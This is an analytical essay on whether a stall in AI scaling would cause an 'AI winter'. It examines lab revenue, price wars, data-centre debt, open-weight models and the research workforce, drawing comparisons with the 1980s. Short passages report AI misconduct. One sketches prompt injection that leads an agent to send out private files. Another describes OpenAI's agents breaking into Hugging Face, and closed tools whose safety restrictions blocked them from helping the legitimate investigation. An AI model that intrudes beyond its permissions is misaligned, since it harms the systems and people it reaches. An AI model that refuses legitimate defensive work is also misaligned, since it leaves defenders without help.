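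A budget that depends on customers can therefore fall further, in percentage terms, than government research funding did in the second winter. The lab's budget in the example falls 56% before any price war, while DARPA's information sciences budget fell 37%. But AI labs' budgets are far larger. If OpenAI had kept only a tenth of its 2025 research budget, it would still have spent $1.9 billion, about two and a half times what the whole federal government spent on AI research in 1988, adjusted for inflation. Much of that money presumably goes to computing rather than salaries, so the comparison overstates how many researchers it could support.

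### Whether customers would keep paying

Most customers pay for what the models do today, which works in the labs' favour. Usage-based sales, for which customers pay as they go, made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the nine months, and subscriptions made up the rest. A company that pays to have Claude fix its software this week will probably want more repairs next week, even if it learns that next year's model will be no better.

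Investors often judge renewals by net revenue retention, which is what last year's customers spend now divided by what they spent then. Anthropic reports about 900%, so customers who together spent $1 million a year ago now spend about $9 million. In an AI winter, when the market shrinks, the figure would be below 100%. But retention can be high even when many customers leave. If ten customers each spent $100,000 last year, four of them left and the other six now spend $1.5 million each, retention is still 900%. A single year of rapid growth is also weak evidence of loyalty, because most of this spending is too new for customers to have reviewed it in a bad year.

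Few of these customers have committed to future purchases. Anthropic's contracts for future services were worth $13.8 billion at the end of September, less than its revenue in the third quarter alone. This limits how much revenue can depend on contracts for models that do not exist yet, and it means most customers could cut their spending quickly. Some buy today's models partly because they expect better ones. A bank, for example, may pay for a clumsy assistant for a year so that it is ready to use a good one. A stall would remove that incentive, and nobody knows how many customers buy for that reason.

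Whether customers profit from their purchases is still disputed. Senator cites an MIT project's claim that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. The claim dates from 2025, before the release of the models that brought in most of Anthropic's revenue, and a failed pilot costs a lab little revenue if successful users spend more. More recent evidence is mixed. In *Can enterprise AI pay for the boom?* (Vellante, 2026), Crawford Del Prete, a former president of the market research firm IDC, describes early signs of higher productivity that are "not yet" visible in the numbers. Vellante also cites research by Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo, who found no sign of a payoff outside the technology sector.

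Individual successes are easy to find, but they may not be typical. The accounting firm PwC reported cutting an insurance underwriting process from ten weeks to ten days with Claude, though PwC also sells Claude projects to its clients. In the 1980s, almost every textbook and magazine article on expert systems cited the savings from DEC's XCON system. DEC does seem to have made such savings, but most other companies did not.

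The breadth of spending is better evidence. By September 2026, more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic over the previous year, and about 250 of them had spent more than $10 million. These customers supplied 74% of its revenue, and some 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. Even this many buyers could be wrong about the benefits, as many companies were in 1985. But customers who pay by use can compare the bill with the work every month, which a company that had hired a department of knowledge engineers could not do. If Slok is right about where the payoff is, the safest revenue comes from technology companies, especially for writing software. Other spending depends more on hoped-for benefits and would be cut first.

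### Price competition after a stall

While models keep improving, the lab with the best one can charge more for it. Anthropic charges $50 for a million tokens of output from Fable 5.1 and $10 for the same amount from the weaker Sonnet 5.5. Part of the difference may reflect the cost of running a larger model, and the rest is a premium for quality. In a stall, the leader stops improving and its rivals catch up. Once another lab sells a model as good as Fable at Sonnet's price, Anthropic has no better model to offer and must cut Fable's price by up to 80% or lose customers. Rivals' free models would also push the price down.

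Customers already switch readily between model providers. Sacra describes companies that use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new releases change which model does a task best. The legal software company Spellbook moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) links Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter to a period when its models compared less well with those of OpenAI and others, though he also mentions customers' objections to its data retention rules and a possible summer lull. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% over the previous quarter, down from 144% in the second quarter.

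Price cuts have only slightly reduced revenue so far. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that contractual discounts and lower prices on new models took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters, around 3% of what it would otherwise have been. Parekh expects OpenAI to set its prices with Anthropic's profit margin in mind, now that the margin is public.

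Prices would halve only if labs had spare computing capacity as well as equally good models, and in the autumn of 2026 capacity was short. A lab that rents $5 billion of extra computing at high prices has no reason to cut its own prices that far. But capacity ordered during the boom would keep arriving for a year or more after a stall began, and sales might no longer grow fast enough to fill it. A lab that has to pay for idle chips anyway can sell inference for little more than the cost of electricity, and its rivals then have to match its price. Prices could therefore hold up in the first year of a stall and fall sharply in the second.

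Labs could relieve the pressure by spending less on training, but none would want to be the first to cut back. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI. A lab that takes this view will keep looking for a way out of a stall for as long as it can afford to, because a competitor might find one. Research spending would then fall later than profits, and labs with other income could sustain it longest. Google runs its models on chips it designs and earns most of its money from advertising, so it could sell inference at a price that left Anthropic and OpenAI nothing for research and still fund its own. If that drove some labs out of the market, the survivors could raise prices again, but fewer labs would be doing research.

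## Share prices, debt and the data-centre build-out

Existing customers might keep a lab going through a stall, but the companies that build its data centres are counting on sales several times larger than today's. AI research in the 1980s had no building boom of this size. This difference makes a mild setback less likely, because a stall could set off a financial crash that spreads to the labs.

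The largest builders are Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. Their combined capital spending exceeded $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald's (2026) tally of the companies' own figures. At that rate they spend $3 billion every 32 hours, about as much as companies invested in expert systems in all of 1985, adjusted for inflation. Some of the money has little to do with AI. About $28 billion of Amazon's $79 billion, for example, went to businesses other than its cloud division. The four plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026 and have told investors to expect more in 2027. They spent about $250 billion in 2024, so even a two-thirds cut from this year's level would only return spending to about where it was two years ago.

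Until recently these companies could pay for construction out of profits, but their free cash flow, the cash a business brings in minus its capital spending, has fallen quickly. The four had a combined $62 billion over the year to September, down from $209 billion a year before, and Amazon, Google and Meta each had negative free cash flow in the latest quarter. A company with negative free cash flow has to use up savings, borrow or sell shares, and many now borrow. Stan (2026) reports in *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* that the biggest data-centre operators, or "hyperscalers", issue 10% of the world's investment-grade bonds (debt that rating agencies consider fairly safe), up from less than 1% in 2024.

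They have also promised to keep buying. At the end of September, Google had purchase commitments of $924 billion, plus $152 billion in obligations such as leases that had not yet begun.

### From a disappointing model to a smaller research budget

If the labs trained two much larger models and neither was noticeably better than the one before, customers would keep paying for the models they have, but analysts would stop expecting sales to multiply and would lower their revenue forecasts.

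Chip orders would then fall much faster than sales, because a data-centre operator buys most of its chips for growth. A hypothetical operator with 100 units of computing in use, whose chips last five years, replaces 20 units a year and orders enough extra to meet the demand it expects.

| Expected growth in demand | Ordered for growth | Replacements | Total order | Change in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
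| 64% | 64 | 20 | 84 | |
| 20% | 20 | 20 | 40 | −52% |
| None | 0 | 20 | 20 | −76% |

Economists call this the accelerator effect. In the middle row, chip sales halve even though customers use more AI every year. If use stays level, chip sales fall by three quarters. Loyal existing customers therefore protect a lab much more than they protect the chipmakers.

Lenders would react next, by asking data-centre companies for higher interest or refusing to renew their loans. These companies expect to repay what they borrowed from rent, which comes largely from labs and other AI companies whose forecasts would just have fallen. "Neoclouds", smaller companies that rent out AI chips, would probably get into difficulty first, since they have more debt and lower profits than the hyperscalers.

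By then the labs would find it expensive to raise money, because each new share would sell for less. When Anthropic listed on the stock market in November, it sold about 1.42 billion new shares at $83 each and received about $118 billion before fees. At half the price, the same shares would have brought in $59 billion. A lab that spends more than it earns would have to accept the lower price or cut its costs. Long contracts fix most of its computing bill a year or more ahead, so it could save soonest on hiring, computing rented at short notice and plans for the next large model. The cuts would therefore fall heavily on research.

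Share prices can fall within hours of bad news, and chip orders within a quarter or two. Loans become a problem only when they fall due, and research budgets might not shrink until a year or two after the first disappointing model. Bernstein and Cummings (2026) point out in *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* that Google can largely pay for its AI lab out of advertising profits, so it could avoid cutting its research budget.

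In the 1980s a market crash affected research less directly, because government agencies funded most academic work and took years to cut spending after the market fell. Today investors and suppliers finance the data centres and, through the labs, much of the leading research. A research downturn could therefore follow a crash sooner than it did then, but it may also be shorter, since investors can restore funding faster than a government programme can.

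### Suppliers that finance their own customers

Circular financing ties companies more closely together. In a circular deal, a supplier gives money to a customer, which uses it to buy the supplier's products. A chipmaker might invest $10 billion in a lab that then orders $10 billion of chips. The chipmaker records $10 billion of sales and owns part of the lab. Because those sales depend partly on the chipmaker's own investment, they are weaker evidence of demand further down the supply chain. There is nothing improper about this, and car makers have long lent money to people who buy their cars.

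The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2026 identified 14 publicly disclosed examples of such deals since 2023. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026), which summarises the findings, puts the investment at about $300 billion in shares and $650 billion in debt. In return, investors obtained promises of $1.4 trillion in future revenue. The investors were mainly hyperscalers and the recipients were financially weaker AI companies, a handful of which received most of the money and made most of the promises.

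The promises exceed the financing by $450 billion. Even if the recipients spent all the financing on their investors' products, about a third of what they have promised would still have to come from their own customers or new investors, and a stall would threaten both sources.

If a lab gets into trouble, a supplier that owns shares in it loses future orders just as those shares lose value and the money the lab owes it becomes harder to collect. The IMF calls this "wrong-way risk". Bernstein and Cummings make a similar point about the hyperscalers, which would lose both demand for their computing and income from their stakes in the labs if the labs lost business to cheaper models.

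IMF staff have become more worried over the year. In April the IMF wrote that the effect of circular financing on financial stability "appears modest currently". In October it named a fall in AI-related shares and debt as one of three main risks to markets. Hedge funds and other investors have also borrowed to buy AI shares, and some would have to sell in a falling market to repay their lenders. Vamvakidis and Wu add that governments have much less room than in the past to support the economy after a shock, because public debt is high and inflation has returned. This affects how long a downturn would last more than how deep it would be.

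Only part of the funding is circular, however. When Anthropic listed its shares, seven companies that make chips or rent out computing (AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC) bought $26.0 billion of them in a separate sale (Anthropic, 2026). The public offering raised another $93.5 billion. Suppliers therefore provided 22% of the money through the separate sale, and most of the rest presumably came from investors that do not sell chips or computing.

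### How much revenue the data centres need

In September 2026, Bernstein and Cummings, who think AI is in a bubble, estimated that the hyperscalers need $13 trillion to $18 trillion in revenue over ten years to justify their investments. In October they compared this with several independent estimates collected by Callum Williams of The Economist. Those estimates agree fairly closely that the companies need $2.4 trillion to $3.0 trillion of extra AI revenue a year by 2030, five to six times what they earn from AI now.

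Warren and Gildea (2026) are more optimistic about the present in *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, published by the newsletter Exponential View. They estimate that revenue from AI infrastructure is 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres in service. But revenue has to grow 64% a year to cover the cost of the data centres companies have committed to for the next two years.

| | Bernstein and Cummings | Warren and Gildea |
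|---|---|---|
| What revenue has to do | Justify the investment | Cover the yearly cost |
| Data centres counted | Hyperscalers' large investments, with revenue needed by 2030 | Those in service, and those committed for the next two years |
| Position today | Revenue is a fifth to a sixth of what they need | Revenue is 143% of cost |
| Growth needed | About 50% to 57% a year for four years | 64% a year for two years |

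The growth rates for Bernstein and Cummings are converted from their figures, assuming four years of steady growth from 2026. The two results are close, though the match is rough because the definitions of revenue are probably not identical. Today's data centres can cover their costs while the whole programme still needs revenue to grow by more than half every year.

Both results depend on assumptions that could reasonably be different. Bernstein and Cummings list the discount rate (the yearly return investors require), the depreciation schedule, taxes and the path of revenue. The depreciation schedule sets the number of years over which a company spreads the price of a chip. Google uses six years for most servers, so a $60,000 server adds $10,000 a year to costs. Over four years, it would add $15,000 a year. If the yearly cost in Warren and Gildea's estimate were entirely depreciation over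 six years, switching to four would reduce the cover from 143% to 95%. The real effect would be smaller, because buildings last longer than chips and electricity costs the same either way.

A stall would matter far more than any of these choices. If covering the committed data centres means that revenue equals their yearly cost, and revenue grows at a rate g for two years, then

share of cost covered = (1 + g)² / 1.64²

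Revenue would cover 73% of the cost if it grew 40% a year, 54% if it grew 20%, and 37% if it did not grow. It might well keep growing in a stall, as more companies learned to use existing models. Amazon expects its cloud business, which sells much besides AI, to grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. But even 40% growth, which would be high for most industries, would leave 27% of the cost uncovered.

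Some of the committed data centres may not open, though. Warren and Gildea note that companies can still cut chip orders that suppliers have not delivered. Cancelling these orders would shift the loss from the buyers to the chipmakers, and the sooner investors recognised a stall, the more orders the buyers could cancel.

### Three scares between 2024 and 2026

Three investor scares have tested parts of this chain. Models kept improving through all three, so none shows what investors would do if larger training runs brought no improvement for years.

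The first scare came in November 2024, when The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's next large model had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on its predecessor. Bloomberg reported similar trouble at Google and Anthropic, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from larger initial training runs had levelled off. This could have been the start of a stall if the labs had had no other way to improve their models. But OpenAI had already released o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before it answers, and in December it announced a much stronger successor.

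Investment kept rising. Fitzgerald's figures imply that spending by the four largest builders rose from an average of about $62 billion a quarter in 2024 to about $114 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Shares in Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, did fall 17% on one day in January 2025, but that was because the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong model that seemed cheap to train, and investors feared that good models would need fewer chips. The continued investment suggests that builders will ignore a few months of doubt when a replacement method is already in sight, but it is weak evidence of how they would respond to a stall without one.

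OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users found it a modest improvement, and some complained that OpenAI had withdrawn an older model they preferred. Technology shares dipped later that month. Around the same time, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said investors were overexcited, and a claim circulated that 95% of companies' AI pilots were failing. The disappointment with GPT-5 mostly reflected long-standing high expectations. METR measured the model's time horizon at about two and a quarter hours, up from 50 minutes for the best models in March.

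Spending rose again. In September Nvidia announced plans to invest as much as $100 billion in OpenAI, which would buy Nvidia's chips, and over the next year the four builders' quarterly capital spending rose from $114 billion to $210 billion. Conditions were favourable, since the US Federal Reserve resumed cutting interest rates that same September. A similar disappointment while rates were rising would have been a harder test of whether spending would hold up.

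In the third scare, in the autumn of 2026, some shares crashed. Nvidia's shares fell 47.5% between their peak on 6 October and 20 November, and the company lost more than $2.5 trillion in market value (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*). The Nasdaq index, which contains many technology companies, fell 17.9% over the same weeks. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost almost 13% on 29 October, its worst trading day ever (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Its cloud revenue had more than doubled, but growth in its search business had slowed and its free cash flow had turned negative.

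Investors feared that companies could not keep spending at this pace, but they had other worries too. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned over a scandal (the board reinstated him on 23 November), and Reuters reported that regulators were examining the company's accounting. Voters had backed local bans on new data centres, Congress was considering tighter controls on chip exports, and credit was becoming more expensive. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks tank as AI sell-off deepens ahead of Nvidia earnings* (2026) reported that traders considered a rise in US interest rates in December almost certain. Because all this happened at once, nobody can say how much of the fall came from doubts about AI. Few of those doubts can have been about scaling, because METR reported on 20 November, the day Nvidia's shares dropped 14%, that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months.

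So far the fall in share prices has not visibly affected chip orders. Nvidia's quarterly revenue was 103% higher than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Shares Lose 26% Through Nov. 28 as Market Reassesses Valuation* (2026), and in mid-November the company raised its revenue forecast for 2027. Microsoft had trimmed its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion in October, but it blamed late deliveries and said demand still exceeded supply. These signs are early, because the builders announced their current plans before the worst of the November fall. Companies usually update such plans in their quarterly reports, and the next ones should come around the end of January.

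Anthropic's listing tested whether a lab could still raise money in a falling market. Its shares began trading on 19 November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, in the largest listing in history (Combs, 2026, *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*). They reached $115.10 on the first day. On 24 November they fell as low as $75.61 and closed at $81.91, below the offering price of $83 (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*). By 4 December they had risen to $91.88 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading*).

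These swings made little difference to Anthropic's research budget, because it had completed the sale on 20 November. The $118 billion it received is more than one and a half times the contract payments due in the year from the end of September. Even at the lowest price on 24 November, the same shares would have raised about $107 billion. Investors were still willing to put that much into a lab six weeks into a steep fall in AI shares, but its revenue had grown more than twelvefold in a year and its models were still improving. A lab seeking money after a year without progress would have no such growth or improvement to offer. OpenAI, which depended far more on investors in 2025 than Anthropic does now, would be more exposed if it had to raise money after such a year.

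## Deployed systems and open-weight models after progress stops

Even if a crash halved a lab's budget, the models it had already trained would remain as capable as before. *The end of the winters* (Fenollosa, 2025) therefore concludes that the worst to expect is an "AI autumn". It argues that earlier winters left researchers with mostly useless models, whereas today's could stay valuable for decades even if they never improved by another 1%. This slightly overstates the contrast, because the 1980s also produced a few systems that worked well.

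### XCON and the software that outlived the winter

DEC built computers to order. Customers could combine processors, memory, disks, cabinets and cables in a vast number of ways, and an order might leave out parts or include parts that did not fit together. John McDermott's program XCON, originally called R1, took an order and produced diagrams of the finished machine. It used rules such as "if a disk drive has no controller and a slot is free, put a controller in the slot" (a simplified example). Many programs of the time tried one candidate solution after another until something worked. *R1* (McDermott, 1980) describes how the program instead matched its rules against the order and went straight to a single acceptable configuration. This avoided most of the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill had complained about.

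According to the usual account, repeated in Communications of the ACM, XCON eliminated a lengthy review and testing process and cut months from the delivery of DEC's VAX computers. DEC's reported savings of more than $40 million a year far exceeded the likely cost of the 59 people who maintained its expert systems, so XCON was worth keeping.

XCON needed 59 people because its rules described DEC's products, and DEC kept changing the products. Each new disk drive required new rules, and someone had to check that they didn't conflict with the old ones. *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*, a 1989 account from DEC's own team, cites a 1987 paper about coping with "the problems of a very large rulebase". If DEC had dismissed all 59 people, XCON would still have configured the 1989 product line correctly in 1995, but few customers would have wanted those products by then.

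Rule-based software stayed in use through the winter as "business logic" and became central to network security, according to Communications of the ACM. A closer precedent for a language model is the handwriting reader that Bell Labs built from neural networks. Researchers trained it on handwritten digits, and in 1996 the technology went into NCR's commercial cheque-reading machines. Banks used it for years, yet neural networks remained a marginal research subject until the 2010s.

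This use did not keep the research funded. DEC kept its savings and NCR sold machines, but neither had to pay for the next generation of AI research, and grants became harder to get. Fenollosa may therefore be wrong that language models' continued usefulness rules out a winter in funding, even if they do stay useful. Use and research are more closely connected now, because the companies that sell inference also do much of the research, but that connection depends on their having money left after serving customers.

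### What decays around a fixed model

A trained language model is a file of numbers that doesn't change with use. Changes in the world will make it less useful, but far more so for some jobs than for others. A model could summarise letters about equally well in ten years, while one that advises on tax will give out-of-date rates within a year or so unless somebody supplies the new ones.

Supplying them is fairly easy, because the model can search the web or its user can put current documents into the request. Kimi K3.1 Pro accepts requests of up to a million tokens, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. That is roughly 750,000 words, enough for several long product manuals. Looking things up does not change the habits a model learned in training, though. A programming assistant trained in 2026 would probably keep writing code in the style of 2026 even when given newer documentation.

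Agents also depend on other companies' software. When a bank or an airline changes the interface that programs use to reach its systems, the agent's connection breaks and someone has to repair it. This is ordinary software maintenance, and today's models can do much of it.

Security is harder to maintain, because attackers can study a fixed model for years and share what works. For example, they can hide instructions in a web page or an e-mail and trick an agent that reads it into sending out private files. Models vary in how well they resist this kind of hijacking. In tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, appeared potentially more robust than other Chinese models, but the tests covered only attacks the testers knew about in 2026. Companies can add filters around an old model and update them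 separately, but agents with access to money or confidential records would probably become outdated fastest.

Customers can also lose a closed model altogether, as some of OpenAI's did when it withdrew an older model in August 2025. Providers retire models mostly to free chips for better ones, so a stall would remove the usual reason to retire them. Bankruptcy is the greater danger, but the weights would be among the failed lab's most valuable assets, and a buyer would want to sell inference again. Customers would therefore more likely face an interruption than a permanent loss.

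### The cost of upkeep

Labs do not publish what it would cost to maintain a model without trying to improve it, but a rough estimate is possible. Training on text takes about

C ≈ 6·N·D

operations, where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens it trains on. For a given model, the cost is therefore proportional to the amount of text. If developers trained it on 30 trillion tokens, a refresh with one trillion tokens of newer text costs about a thirtieth as much as the original run.

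Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the run would have cost about $700 million, and a successor with ten times the computation would cost about $7 billion. The table shows the cost, in millions of dollars, of two ways to maintain the old model for a year. The more expensive one uses ten trillion tokens, because developers may have to mix in old text to keep the model from forgetting it. It also repeats some of the reinforcement learning, at a fifth of the cost of the original run.

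| Upkeep for one year | New text | Reinforcement learning | 100 engineers at $500,000 | Total | Share of a $7 billion successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 23 | 0 | 50 | 73 | 1% |
| Heavy | 233 | 140 | 50 | 423 | 6% |

These inputs are guesses that could each be off by a factor of two or three, and neither case includes the cost of serving customers. But Anthropic spent $423 million on compute and infrastructure about every four days in the third quarter of 2026, so upkeep would be cheap for a company of its size even if these estimates were far too low. DEC had to pay for XCON's maintenance by itself, while a lab with 40 million customers could cover the heavy version by charging each about $11 a year.

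### More use from the same model

Companies take years to find uses for a new technology, so they would still be finding uses for today's models well into a stall. Senator counted papers with language models in their titles at AAAI's annual conference and found two in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. At the companion conference for applications already in service, none appeared until 2025, when they made up four of the nine papers on such applications. Senator also cites a Stanford survey in which 78% of organisations used AI for at least one function. That leaves few organisations to start using AI, but the figure includes those that use it for only one function and those that use older kinds of AI.

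Expert systems had less room to grow than language models because each handled only a small part of a professional's work. Senator gives the example of medical diagnosis, which takes up so little of a doctor's day that automating it did not help much. A language model can also draft letters, summarise records and check bills. Models improved throughout the recent growth in spending, so nobody knows how much of that growth would have happened without the improvements.

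People also keep discovering what an existing model can do. GLM-5.3 came out in August 2026. In late October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of findings, reported that the model could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 for each of six releases. People discover harmless uses in the same way.

Running costs can fall as well. Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before. Building a small model that matches an older large one doesn't require an advance in capability, so developers could keep doing this in a stall, at least until they ran out of ways to shrink models. Cheaper inference would make some uses worthwhile that now cost too much, such as having a model read every document a company receives.

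Better working procedures can improve a model's results without changing its parameters. In one of Moonshot's internal tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro built a simulation of a walking human, then used 167 assignments and 420 reviews to find out why the figure kept falling over. The figure had been collapsing within seconds, and by the end it walked for 11.2 seconds. A single test chosen by the model's maker is only an illustration, but most software teams already work by repeatedly trying and checking.

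Many of the improvements in 2026 came from post-training, which is further training of a base model that has finished its initial training on text. K3.1 Pro is a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training, and its score on Moonshot's own test of long coding tasks rose from 56% to 61%. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai attributes every gain in GLM-5.3 to post-training on the same base model as GLM-5.2. So if only base models stalled, progress might hardly slow for a year or two. But post-training also uses more computation, and in a full scaling stall its gains would stop too. The remaining gains would come from adoption, cheaper inference and better procedures.

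### How far open-weight models trail

Anyone who has a copy of a model can keep using it even if its developer goes out of business. The strongest model that anyone can download is Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot published on 4 November 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, scored it at 337 on a broad index of ability, against 368 for the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2. Raschka measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December, the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model.

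Other estimates vary with the test. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), run their own evaluations. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, eight of which use private questions.

| Estimate | Open-weight models | What the test covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 3 months |
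| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available since January | General ability | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Computer security | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Computer security | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Best available | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Best available | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

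The shorter estimates of the lag probably overstate the open models' abilities, since developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not. Results that Amazon (2026) published when it released Ergo illustrate this. On DeepSWE, a public programming test, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9% and Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.3%. On software tasks from Amazon's own businesses, which Amazon keeps out of training data, Kimi scored 58.6% and Opus 85.3%. Amazon is not a neutral judge, since it sells access to Ergo and owns part of Anthropic. But even on the private tasks, Kimi beat GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released in April, so the lag seems to be around half a year.

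The lag between open-weight and closed models has also been fairly steady. Raschka found that the main open-weight models released since 2024 were mostly two to six months behind when they came out, even while the best models were improving enormously. If closed models stopped improving, open-weight developers who kept up their pace would catch up within a year. They might well slow down, though, either because they ran into the same obstacle or because their own investors lost patience.

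Models like these are also good enough for paid work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write that nobody used DeepSeek's R1, the open model that alarmed investors in January 2025, for economically valuable work. But by August 2026 they judged GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that had earned Anthropic so much money.

Using an open-weight model costs little at low volume. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Hosting one privately is expensive. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1,400 gigabytes at half a byte each. Eight chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each could just hold them, but an operator would want about sixteen to leave working space. At $3 an hour per chip,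 that comes to $48 an hour, or about $35,000 a month. The same $48 buys 4.8 million output tokens from Moonshot, so private hosting saves money only for someone who needs more than about 1,300 tokens a second around the clock. That is roughly the output of 27 agents each writing 50 tokens a second without a break. A large company could use that much, and everyone else can rent the model from a hosting company.

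### What published weights guarantee

Buyers of expert-system tools in the 1980s had no such fallback. Products such as IntelliCorp's KEE and Inference's ART were proprietary, so when a vendor stopped supporting a product, its customers could not legally copy the program or easily move it to a new type of computer. NASA's CLIPS, developed in the mid-1980s and influenced by ART, was an exception. NASA wrote it in the common programming language C and distributed the source code, and programmers can still download it, long after Inference disappeared. But like the commercial tools, CLIPS came without rules, so its users had to write their own, whereas a file of published weights already contains what the model learned.

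Once thousands of people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot take them back, so available capability cannot easily fall below that model's level. If every closed lab stopped serving its models tomorrow, customers could move to Kimi K3.1 Pro and would lose between three and ten months of progress, provided that hosting companies had enough chips and governments let people use a Chinese model.

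Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, needed this kind of fallback during the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. According to 凤凰网's *中国开源模型三连击，梁文锋开最后一枪？* (2026), safety restrictions stopped some closed tools from helping with the investigation. The team ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead, examined more than 17,000 actions by the intruders and contained the attack.

Someone other than the developer could also pay for the upkeep. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train. On the assumptions used above, that run cost about $8 million, and a refresh with a thirtieth as much text would cost under $300,000, which a hosting company or a university could afford. Refreshing Kimi K3.1 Pro, a later and larger model, would cost more.

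### Who would pay for the next open model

Publishing a model's weights keeps the model available but doesn't by itself fund the next one. As Tom's Hardware points out, almost anyone with a modern rack of AI chips can run Kimi K3 and charge for it. Its developer, Moonshot, ran out of computing capacity and had to stop taking new subscribers three days after announcing the model. Krywko (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*, explains that publishing the weights made sense for a company in that position because other firms could use their own machines to spread the model much further. Several American hosting companies offered it as soon as the weights came out, but their customers' payments may contribute little or nothing to Moonshot's research.

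Some open-weight developers may also depend on the closed labs for training material. In distillation, a developer sends many requests to a stronger model, records its answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. This is cheaper than repeating the trial and error that produced the stronger model, but the copy learns only what the answers contain. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a reason for Kimi K3's weakness at writing software attacks. That would make sense if the closed models had refused most requests for such attacks, leaving few answers to copy.

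Nobody outside the open-weight developers knows how much they rely on distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic have warned the US government about it, but they compete with the companies they accuse. Moonshot reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A model that simply imitates another does not usually beat it, but a developer can combine answers from several closed models with its own reinforcement learning, so a high score does not rule out distillation. During a stall, distillation would help open models catch up because the models they copy would not be improving. It would do little to end the stall, because it cannot supply an ability that no existing model has.

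Companies may also stop publishing model weights. Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 in 2024, when it was 71 days behind the best closed model. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark without the weights. An open version had appeared by December, but it scored 28.1% on Amazon's private tasks, less than half Kimi K3.1 Pro's score. Alibaba published a strong Qwen model in July 2025 but did not release the weights of Qwen 3.6 Plus the following spring. Developers can also leave capabilities out of the models they release. Moonshot cut hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data before releasing the weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

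A stall would give companies another reason to withhold their best models' weights. While models improve quickly, a published model will be out of date within months. In a stall, it might remain among the best for years, and rivals could sell it throughout. Companies that earn their money elsewhere would lose less by publishing. Amazon gives away the weights of Ergo, but it also rents out computing, so it can profit whenever a customer runs the model on its chips.

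## The size and direction of the research workforce

A scaling stall would last until somebody found a better method, and far more people could look for one now than in 1987. The larger workforce would help only if enough researchers kept their jobs and access to computers, and enough of them were studying approaches other than language models.

### How many researchers there are

Nobody counted AI researchers in the 1980s, so any comparison has to use substitutes.

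| Measure | Then | Latest | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference attendance | 5,334 (AAAI, 1986) | 101,120 (major conferences, 2025) | 19 times |
| Papers accepted by AAAI | 161 (1990) | about 3,000 (2025) | 19 times |
| Computer science doctorates a year, United States and Canada | 625 (1989) | 1,909 (2025) | 3 times |

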